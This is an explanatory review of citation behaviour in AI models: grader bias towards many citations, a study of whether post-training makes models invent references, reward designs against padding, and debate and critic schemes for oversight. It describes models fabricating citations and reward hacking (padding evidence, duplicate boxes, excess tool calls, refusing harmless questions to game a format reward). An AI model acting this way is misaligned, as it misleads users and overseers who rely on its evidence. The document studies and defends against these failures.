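Opening every source takes time, so a person or model grading answers in training may not do it. Such a grader can judge only how well supported the answers look. Suppose two models answer the Belderol question. One links to the drug label. The other gives the same dose with six references: the label, four sources about kidney disease in general, and one that doesn't exist. A grader who opens none of them may well prefer the second answer. If training rewards the answers that such graders prefer, the model learns to invent references or to pad its answers with real ones that add nothing.

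### What graders reward

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let people put their own questions to two anonymous search chatbots and vote for the better answer. They used 12,652 votes to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning, and found that answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, a judge model also sorted the citations by whether the cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

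Researchers seem less swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that, on a voting site for scientific questions, supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant ones hurt it. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 votes from that site, where voters could open the sources. After controlling for length and content, they found that one standard deviation more citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning, while the same increase in the variety of sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance. But *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that citation count was almost decisive in votes on literature reviews, so an academic setting doesn't always remove the bias towards answers with more citations.

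Hou and colleagues also had four open models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. None clearly favoured a higher count, but they favoured variety by 5.2 to 7.5 points, much more than the researchers did. They would rate a list of ten different invented papers as varied as a list of ten real ones.

### A preregistered study of invented references

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training of this kind explains fabricated references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

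The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known sources, 100 were about real but obscure ones, and 100 were about sources that don't exist. The 12 models came from three families of open models and had 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The models had no documents or search tools, so every reference came from memory.

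Each model answered every question under four prompts:

- The question alone.
- The question with a request for at least two academic citations.
- The question with a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.
- The question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, and no mention of sources.

A program looked up the citations in bibliographic and court databases, and a judge model with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations were fabricated, so an answer with no citations counted as clean.

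| Models | Question alone | Asked for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The fabrication rate rose 39.5 points in post-trained models and fell 8.3 points in base models, a difference of 47.8 points that was similar in all three fields. The figure for base models is low because they mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so it isn't evidence of restraint. Naboulsi later added three more models, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, and nobody knows why it behaved like a post-trained model. With all 15 models, the difference was 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models therefore held up, but the rate did not fall in every base model.

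Length isn't the main cause of the fabrication, although asking for citations may produce longer answers with more room for references. Under the fourth prompt, which asked for length, post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of answers, compared with 73.8% when they were asked for citations.

The number of citations explains part of the rise. The prompt asks for at least two, and a single fake counts against the whole answer. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with two has a 64% chance of containing at least one fake. When Naboulsi adjusted for citation count in the 15-model analysis, the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference.

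Fabrication also rose steeply over the stages of post-training. For obscure sources, it went from 4.8% of answers in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. The next table covers all questions and prompts.

| Family | Base | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
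| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Most of the rise came from the imitation stage, when no grader scores the model's own answers. That is some evidence against the reward explanation, although the people who chose the examples may have preferred ones that looked well sourced. Preference training then added 12 to 16 points.

The published counts also suggest that the models mainly learned to cite more often. Among OLMo-2 answers that cited anything checkable, about 64% contained a fake citation in both the base model and the final version. For the 70B family, the share was just under half in both. The share rose only in the 8B family, from roughly 44% to 66%.

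Finally, Naboulsi built a simple grader that scored answers only on surface features, namely the number of citations, their format, and whether author and journal names looked plausible. Across 3,600 pairs of OLMo-2 answers, it chose the final version's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties, so the grader was rewarding quantity. A developer who used such a grader would favour the model that fabricates more, but the experiment doesn't show how developers' actual graders behave.

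### What the study did not confirm

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure sources. In those cases, a real reference exists to cite, but the model probably can't recall its details, so a reward for looking well sourced should be most likely to make it invent them.

Neither analysis found clear evidence that training increased fabrication more for obscure sources than for well-known ones. With 12 models, each stage of training raised the odds of fabrication by 9% more for obscure sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 15 models, the estimated difference was slightly negative. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, partly because it included 12 models instead of the 23 Naboulsi had planned. The second had an 83% chance, so its result is stronger evidence against the pattern.

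Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the main result. A post-trained model that can't look anything up may invent two citations because the prompt requires them, even if no grader ever rewarded fake ones. The length prompt can't rule this out.

Naboulsi's verdict on whether training rewards cause models to invent references is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that varies the reward. A developer could train two copies of one base model, rewarding one for every citation and the other only for citations that a checker confirms. If the first copy then invented more references than the second under the same prompts, the reward would be the cause.

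The rates are rough. One person labelled all the citations used to test the judge, and the judge was right in only 48 of 60 sampled cases where it called a citation fabricated. The rates also may not hold for commercial models or systems with retrieval, which the study didn't test.

### Closed sets and existence checks

The most direct defence is to let the model cite only from a closed list of sources. Like numbering passages, this prevents invented sources but not wrong choices. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that belongs at a given point in a text, choosing only from papers it has already retrieved. The model is rewarded for picking the paper the original author cited, so it gets no reward for an equally good alternative. Retrieval without such a restriction protects less. Naboulsi cites a study in which legal research tools that search a case-law database still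 hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

If the model can cite any source, a program has to look each one up. Human authors don't always look up their sources. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, Hale (2026) reported that KPMG's report was full of AI hallucinations.

Database lookups can be unreliable. On 50 hand-checked citations in Naboulsi's data, the lookup program alone matched the human label 46% of the time. It missed real works that its databases didn't cover, and it passed fakes. Of 20 citations it had confirmed, 8 were fabricated. When the judge model rechecked 6,852 confirmed citations, it rejected 26.8% as fabricated. A fake citation can pass a lookup by combining a genuine identifier with another work's title and author names, so the program should check that all the details belong to the same work.

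Format checks are weaker still. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes a reward for matching a text's citation markers to its reference list. The score rose from −0.93 to 0.82 in the first 100 training steps. The paper doesn't report gaming, but a list of invented papers would pass the same check if the markers matched it.

### Credit for saying that there is no source

Naboulsi's third prompt, which said that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, cut fabrication sharply. These are the shares of answers with a fabricated citation across base and post-trained models together:

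| Source asked about | Question alone | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Nonexistent | 55.0% | 13.9% |

The share of answers with any citation also fell, from 67.7% to 31.9%, so the models probably withheld some real references as well.

Developers can build the same incentive into training. Suppose a real citation earns 1 point, "I found no source" earns 0, and a fake costs *c* points. A model that thinks its reference has probability *p* of being real gains by citing it only if

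*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If fake citations carry no penalty, guessing always raises the model's expected score. With a penalty of *c* = 1, the model should cite only if it is more than 50% sure the evidence is real, and with *c* = 3, more than 75%. Checker errors lower these thresholds. If the checker misses 22% of fakes and gives them full credit, the 50% threshold drops to 36%.

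A model that gets credit for declining may learn to decline when it shouldn't. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. The smallest model learned to refuse harmless questions too, and a stronger model judged 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs on clear-cut questions to be reward hacking. Developers should therefore give credit for "no source found" only when they know no source exists, and count it as a miss otherwise.

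### Scoring support instead of count

A reward can ignore the number of citations and score each claim on its evidence. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, works this way:

1. A program calculates the share of cited source numbers that match a stored snippet. If the model cites four and three exist, the score is 0.75.
2. A judge model reads each claim with its cited snippets and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
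3. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. If not, the claim still gets full marks.

The last rule removes the reason to attach a reference to every sentence. EvidenceRL also rewards a model when evidence supports its reasoning, but it scores the reasoning as a whole.

The weak point is the check on whether the evidence supports the answer. Yao and colleagues compared a reward based on keywords from the reference answer with one that also looked for keywords describing visual evidence. Adding the visual keywords made reward hacking worse. In the smallest model, its rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear-cut questions and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. The model could earn the extra reward by naming objects whether or not they were in the image. A judge model that checked meaning reduced hacking, but Yao and colleagues tested it on charts instead of safety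 questions, so the two checks aren't directly comparable.

Even a reward based on the model's own use of the text can lead to padding. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, scored a citation by how much the cited sentences raise the probability of the statement they are meant to support:

reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

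Adding a slightly relevant sentence to the citation tends to raise the first term and lower the second, and the formula has no penalty for the extra sentence.

The researchers sampled up to ten citations for each statement, picked the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it to the model's original citation. The preferred citations were slightly longer on average, and the model learned to write longer citations. To correct this, the researchers used length balancing, which adds random nearby sentences to the original citation so that length no longer indicates which citation is preferred. In the table, precision measures whether the cited text supports the statement, and recall measures how fully the statement is supported. Both were measured on one question set.

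| Training | Tokens per citation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
| 2,000 examples, no balancing | 152.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2,000 examples, balanced | 105.7 | 82.3 | 69.4 |
| 8,000 examples | 195.2 | 75.3 | 63.6 |

Balancing worked at first, but with four times as many examples, citations grew to more than twice their original length and both scores fell from their peak. Developers should watch citation length throughout training.

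### Penalties for surplus evidence

*Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to mark its evidence in an image with boxes. At first the reward measured only recall, meaning how well the model's best box overlapped each correct region, and the model listed every box it could. The researchers then added precision, the average overlap between each of the model's boxes and its nearest correct region, and used the mean of the two as the reward.

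Suppose there is one correct region. A model that draws ten boxes, one perfect and nine in empty areas, gets 1 for recall and 0.1 for precision, a mean of 0.55. A model that draws a single box with an overlap of 0.7 gets 0.7 for both, so it now scores higher. But ten copies of the perfect box would still score 1 on both measures, because the formula doesn't check for repeats.

A model may pad its evidence with duplicates. *VLM-R1* (2025) found that a model trained to detect objects drew redundant and repeated boxes and still earned a high reward. A penalty for drawing more boxes than there were objects stopped this. *ImageDoctor* (2025), which marks flaws in generated pictures, instead penalises heavily overlapping boxes, and gives full marks for drawing no box when a picture has no flaw.

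Models can also game the size of a box. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that shrink boxes to a single pixel or stretch them over the whole image to raise their hit rate. Both kinds of box score low on overlap, so the danger is greatest when the reward only counts hits. Developers have responded with penalties on box size and, as in ViRL, with overlap thresholds that rise during training.

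The same pattern appears when models call software tools. In a chemistry task, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a model for making all the necessary calls but did not penalize extra ones. The model made an average of 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of cases it used up its budget without answering. Adding a precision term to the reward prevented this. A model rewarded only for including every relevant citation has the same incentive to add unnecessary ones.

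For written answers, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) divides a response into small units and measures precision as the share that are both necessary and correct. It then combines precision with recall, the share of required content covered, using a weighted harmonic mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when one of the two is low. If a model cites ten passages, including the only two that matter, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the equally weighted harmonic mean is only 0.33.

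A penalty for padding that is too strict removes useful evidence. A doctor may want a second independent trial even if the first is enough to support the claim. Penalising pointers that support nothing, or that repeat the same passage, is safer than penalising every pointer beyond the first.

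## Guarding against real evidence that misleads

A program can catch many fabricated references by looking them up, but a genuine source can mislead too. Suppose a model tells the doctor that a patient with moderate kidney disease can take 20 mg of Belderol a day, and quotes the label: "In moderate renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg daily." The page contains those exact words, and they support the claim. The doctor could still make a mistake in any of these situations:

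- The next sentence reads, "Do not use Belderol in these patients if they also take a diuretic", and the patient takes one.
- Last month the drug regulator published a safety notice that lowers the limit to 10 mg.
- The page is a copy of the label on the website of a shop that sells Belderol, and the shop has changed the dose.

To find the problem, a reader has to read beyond the quotation, search for other sources or check who published the page. GopherCite's Red Bull answer was also based on an exact quotation.

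### Accurate citations of unsuitable sources

In *Verified Misguidance* (May 2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues measured how often search chatbots cite real pages that are a poor basis for an answer. They took 11,200 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They put the questions to ten models from five companies and downloaded as many of the cited pages as they could. The resulting dataset, CiteTrace, has 761,495 citations that they could score.

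GPT-4o-mini, a small model, labeled each question by its subject and what the user wanted, and each page by its type and purpose. Fixed tables turned these labels into scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini also scored how accurately the chatbot's sentence reflected the page. Scores of 1 or 2 counted as failures.

| What the score measures | Example of a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the page's purpose fits the question | A promotional page cited for a factual question | 5.1% |
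| Whether this type of source is credible for the subject | A personal blog cited for a medical question | 27.1% |
| Whether the sentence reflects the page | A claim that the page doesn't contain | 30.6% |

The published breakdown implies that about 23% of all citations accurately reflected the cited page but came from an unsuitable type of source or one with the wrong purpose. These made up a third of the citations that passed the accuracy test. A verifier who checks only whether the page supports the claim would miss this problem.

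Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the cited page in 42.3%. Claude Haiku misrepresented the cited page in 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources in 30.1%. Models from the same company had similar results, and Seo and colleagues suggest that each company's search system largely determines the choice of sources. That is plausible, but models from the same company also share training methods, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

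The suitability score depends on the type of source, not the quality of the individual page, so a kidney specialist's blog would fail for a medical question, while an outdated page from a health agency would pass. The researchers could download only 58.3% of the distinct pages, with forums blocking them most often, so they treat their failure rates as minimums. This makes sense for the rate of unsuitable sources, but the rate of misrepresentation could be too high if some pages had changed or downloaded incompletely.

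Asking for more citations may not lead a model to better sources. In answers with up to five citations, 22.4% of the citations were to unsuitable sources, compared with 31.7% in answers with 20 or more. Better reasoning may not improve the choice of sources much either. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources about half as often as its standard model, but the two models' rates of citing unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. For medical questions, developers should therefore consider limiting the search to regulators, health agencies and research journals before any results reach the model.

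### False evidence written to be believed

An exact quotation is also worthless if somebody invented the content of the page. In January 2026, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how much such material changes models' beliefs. They had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles, and then create evidence for each one:

1. A planner drafts several pieces of evidence for the claim.
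2. A reviewer flags anything that conflicts with widely known facts.
3. A refiner rewrites the flagged evidence to remove the conflict while keeping the false message.

The reviewer and refiner repeat their steps for several rounds. The researchers produced 4,800 cases this way and asked seven models to rate each claim from 1, for strong disbelief, to 5, for strong belief. These are GPT-5's average ratings:

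| Evidence supplied | Obvious falsehoods | Subtle distortions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| First drafts | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| After one round of refinement | 2.39 | 3.57 |
| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.91 |

The first drafts barely changed GPT-5's ratings, and slightly lowered them for the subtle distortions. Refined evidence raised the ratings by an average of 93.0% across the models. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, but GPT-5's rise from 1.94 to 3.91 is a move from doubting a claim to mostly believing it. A single piece of refined evidence raised GPT-5's ratings by 85.4%.

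The false evidence also affected models' advice. On 800 questions such as whether to get vaccinated, it changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations, often from cautious to potentially harmful. Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more vulnerable. It gave the subtle distortions an average rating of 4.05 when it reasoned first and 3.36 when it didn't. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the supplied material is coherent than to what they already know.

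Some of this shift is reasonable. Human experts found 89.5% of the evidence credible, and a careful person with no other information would probably have changed their mind too. Because all the claims were false, the ratings don't show whether the models can tell good evidence from bad. In the tests of reliance, a model does well by following its documents even when they contradict its memory. The ratings expose a conflict with those tests, because the same behaviour produces wrong answers when the documents are false.

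As a remedy, the researchers had another model describe what the evidence was meant to make the reader believe, and placed this warning before the evidence. The warnings reduced belief in the false claims by an average of 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. The largest reductions came when GPT-4.1, which had written the evidence, also wrote the warnings, but a real user won't usually know which model wrote a misleading page. The warnings might also make models doubt true claims, which can't be checked with these ratings.

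### The pixel game

A warning can make the reader more careful, but it doesn't supply the missing sentence or the newer safety notice. The main proposal for finding them is to have a second model cite evidence against the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the general idea in *AI safety via debate*, with two models arguing before a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

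They tested it with a game about pictures of handwritten digits:

1. Two players see the picture, but the judge, a small image-recognition network, doesn't.
2. One player names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one.
3. The players take turns revealing one pixel of the handwriting until the judge has seen four or six.
4. The judge picks whichever of the two digits fits those pixels better.

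A player can't fake a pixel but can choose pixels that give a false impression, much as a model can choose a misleading quotation. The table shows the percentage of pictures the judge got right.

| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The test in the last column is demanding because the honest player had to beat all nine possible wrong digits for the same picture. Commitment made a large difference. Without it, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could switch from one wrong digit to another during the game. A model that answers questions can read its evidence before making a claim, but it shouldn't be able to change the claim after its opponent replies.

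The liar did best when passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, where the false digit has a stroke that the real one lacks. The players could reveal only pixels that contained handwriting, so the honest player couldn't point to the empty space where that stroke would have been. Quotations have the same weakness when a claim is about what a document leaves out.

Irving and colleagues also played an informal version in which people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. Players could describe the picture in words, but each could reveal only one pixel. If one player lied about the colour of a spot, the other could reveal it and win. The honest player usually won, and the judge only had to look at the spot the players disagreed about.

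### Debates with verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the pixels with quotations from science-fiction stories. Each story was about 7,000 tokens long, and each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. The debate worked like this:

1. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story, and each receives one of the answers to defend. The judge sees the question and both answers but not the story.
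2. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time. They can read the earlier rounds and respond to them.
3. The debaters put tags around their quotations. A program removes capitals and punctuation, then searches the story for the same words. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer.

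The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer and the judge or a stand-in can ask it questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 60 | 48 |
| One consultant | 78 | 54 |
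| A debate | 88 | 76 |

GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it had the full story, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the model lost by not seeing the text. The human results come from 21 judges but only 47 questions.

When Khan and colleagues generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive one, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a consultant. Persuasive skill can help a consultant defend a wrong answer, but in a debate the opponent can also use it to argue against that answer.

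Model judges initially ignored the verification marks. When the researchers took finished debates and re-marked verified quotations as unverified, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same. They then rewrote the prompt to explain what the marks meant and remind the judge to consider them. After that, accuracy stayed high when the wrong debater's quotations were marked as unverified, but fell when the correct debater's were. The same test is useful for anyone who passes verified quotations to a model, because the model may ignore the marks.

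The researchers also tried debates with only quotations or only arguments. Model judges did best with quotations alone, next best with both, and worst with arguments alone, which made it easier for the wrong side to lie. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read, but the result suggests that a judge should see the evidence before the debaters' explanations of it.

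### What a string match can't detect

A string match checks only the words inside a quotation. If the Belderol label reads, "There is no evidence that doses above 20 mg are safe", the fragment "doses above 20 mg are safe" would pass. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, but readers still wouldn't see the diuretic warning in the next sentence. Showing the whole paragraph would include that warning, but not the regulator's notice on another website.

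When Khan and colleagues read the cases that human judges got wrong, they found that consultants with the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. In 74% of the wrong verdicts involving consultants, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. The judge couldn't tell whether a consultant who offered no contrary evidence was hiding it or had found none.

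In a debate, the opponent can quote the omitted passage if it finds it, and the program can verify that quotation too. In 67% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations at all (the categories overlap). A debate can therefore fail even when every quotation is genuine and one side defends the right answer.

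The stories also made the search for evidence easier than usual, because both debaters had the entire text and nothing outside it mattered. In the Belderol case, two models that had read only the label could debate at length without mentioning the regulator's notice.

### When the judge can see the evidence

Much of the gain in Khan and colleagues' study came from giving the judge information it lacked. When the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information, debate beat simpler prompts on only one of ten question sets. That set was TruthfulQA, on which GopherCite did badly.

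Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the idea on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models of varying strength as judges. Debate was more accurate than consultancy on every type of task. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on what the judge could see:

- If only the debaters could read the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest.
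- If the judge could read the article itself, it did better than with a debate.
- On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, which had no article, debate helped weaker judges slightly or not at all. The strongest judge did worse with it.
- On questions about images that the judge could also see, debate made no significant difference.

A judge that can read the whole Belderol label should therefore see it, with or without a debate. An opponent is more useful when the material is too long for the judge to read or when nobody has found the relevant document yet.

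Kenton and colleagues also let the first model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. Adding an opponent made judges much more likely to notice when the first model's answer was wrong, but also somewhat more likely to reject it when it was right. The net effect depends on how often the first model is right. On the questions with articles, it chose correctly 88% of the time, so an opponent that makes judges reject 1% more of the right answers must help them catch about 7% more of the wrong ones to leave overall accuracy unchanged (0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3). On these questions, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent. The opponent may still be worth having if accepting a wrong dose does more harm than rejecting a right one.

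### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) studies tasks where the judge sees everything but may not be able to work out the answer. It uses programming problems and visual puzzles, with five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge. The stronger model gives an answer and argues for it. Another copy of that model, the critic, then decides whether it agrees and explains why, so neither copy has to defend an answer it believes is wrong.

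The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts, compared with using the first model alone. The score is the average of the judge's F1 for correct answers and its F1 for incorrect ones. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the arguments itself when its verdict was right.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
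|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains for the last two pairs are small enough to be due to chance. For the first pair, the gain dropped to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

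In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just summarised its objection. Because the two conditions were either both met or both unmet in every pair, the study can't show how much each one matters. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

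Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, since verdicts after a single critique matched those after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit from a single critique.

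Elasky and colleagues' design is easy to adapt to citations, though they didn't test them. The critic should receive the claim, the quotation, the full document and its own search tool. It should look for the strongest passage against the claim, including in newer or more authoritative sources. A program can verify the critic's quotations, and the judge should read both passages in context.

Developers should also test the critic on its own. They can collect documents in which a nearby sentence or a newer notice reverses a claim, and measure how often the critic finds the reversal. They should mix in sound claims to see how often it raises a false objection. A critic that misses half the known reversals will often miss misleading quotations, so the doctor shouldn't trust a quotation just because the critic found no problem with it.

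## Putting the evidence before a human verifier: time saved and errors missed

A critic can find evidence against a claim, but a person still has to read that evidence and decide whether the claim is right. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them a mix of right and wrong answers with different kinds of help, then recording how long they take and how many wrong answers they accept.

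### The CSIRO experiment

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published an experiment with 162 people recruited online. For each of three short articles about threatened animals, participants checked five facts that a model had extracted, such as where the study took place and what it found. The model had extracted everything correctly, so the researchers told it to write plausible wrong versions and used these to replace an average of 30% of the answers. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the right location was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada.

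Participants marked each answer right or wrong, with one of three kinds of help:

- The full article as a PDF, which they could search.
- Three paragraphs that a search program had picked from the article.
- A model's explanation of the answer, without the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
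| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the model that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People with the explanation took little more than half the time and were about as accurate, since the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But they accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right, so they must have accepted many wrong ones.

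The published averages let us estimate how many. Let *e* be the share of wrong answers that people accepted and *c* the share of right answers that they accepted. Then:

acceptance = 0.7 × *c* + 0.3 × *e*

accuracy = 0.7 × *c* + 0.3 × (1 − *e*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *c* and gives:

*e* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the full article, that is (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 26%. It is about 19% for the passages and 60% for the explanation. These rates are calculated from the published means, and the researchers did not report them. They are consistent with the paper's separate analysis of wrong answers, in which people with the explanation caught far fewer errors than people with the article (effect size 1.18) or the passages (1.78). An effect size of 0.8 is usually considered large.

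People given the explanation missed more errors than everyone else but were just as confident. They placed more trust in the model that had given the answers, though they trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

The explanation may have done unusually badly because of how the researchers set it up. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or incorrect, but they prompted the model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway, but asking it to argue both sides might have misled fewer people.

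### The cost of checking 60 claims

Suppose a reviewer has a report with 60 claims, 18 of them wrong, and works at the speeds and error rates from the experiment.

| Help | Minutes | Wrong claims accepted, of 18 | Right claims rejected, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Three passages | 33 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Explanation | 25 | 10.7 | 0.8 |

A reviewer given passages instead of the full article finishes about 13 minutes sooner and misses slightly fewer errors, but also rejects about three more correct claims. Rechecking those three in the full article would take a little over two minutes, so the passages still save time.

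Switching from passages to explanations saves less than eight more minutes and lets through about seven more errors. It also avoids about six false alarms, which would have taken four or five minutes in total to recheck. Even counting that time, the switch is worthwhile only if missing an error is less harmful than losing two minutes, and missing a wrong drug dose is far more harmful.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem, especially when errors are rare. If only 10% of the claims were wrong and people accepted right and wrong claims at the same rates as before, they would be 92% accurate with explanations and 84% accurate with passages. But they would still accept three times as many wrong claims with explanations. Anyone comparing ways to present evidence should therefore report the share of wrong claims that people accept, as well as accuracy.

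The times in the table are rough. Irons and colleagues timed only the judgements that people got right, and people may spend more or less time on the ones they get wrong. Participants with the full article checked five facts against the same short text. Reviewers who had to open a different 40-page document for each claim would take much longer, so showing them passages instead would save more time.

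### Who chose the passages?

A search program, not the model that gave the answers, chose the passages. It ranked the article's paragraphs by how well their words matched the answer and the name of the fact, such as "Location of the study". If the model answered "Alberta, Canada" for a study done in Scotland, no paragraph would place the study in Alberta, so the program would probably return paragraphs about the real location, and the reader would see the mistake.

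A model choosing evidence for its own answer might skip those paragraphs and cite one that seems to fit. The 19% over-acceptance rate therefore may not apply when a model picks its own evidence, as it usually must under an evidence requirement.

*HoT* (2025) describes an experiment on whether highlighting evidence helps people check a model's answers. Models answered arithmetic and reading questions and highlighted the facts they were using, in both the question and the answer. Then 63 students judged the answers, either with the highlights or with the highlights removed. With highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognised more of the right answers (84.5%, compared with 78.8%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (54.8%, compared with 72.2%).

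The students had the same text in both conditions, so the highlights seem to have made wrong answers more convincing. Results varied widely between students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the experiment used highlights within a question, not quotations from separate documents. Still, the experiment suggests that people checking evidence the model chose should also see some that the model didn't choose. For the Belderol dose, the interface could show the line the model cited and two more passages from a separate search of the label.

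### Answers that draw on several places

Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers, such as a location, with answers that combined several pieces of information, such as a list of threats to an animal. For simple answers, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For combined answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

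Combined answers are harder to check from excerpts because the evidence for each part may be in a different place. The correct summary of the capercaillie study was that feeding the birds' predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. If the three passages contain the first result but not the second, the reader can't tell whether the second is wrong or appears elsewhere in the article. When the answer is a list, the reader also needs the whole article to check that nothing is missing.

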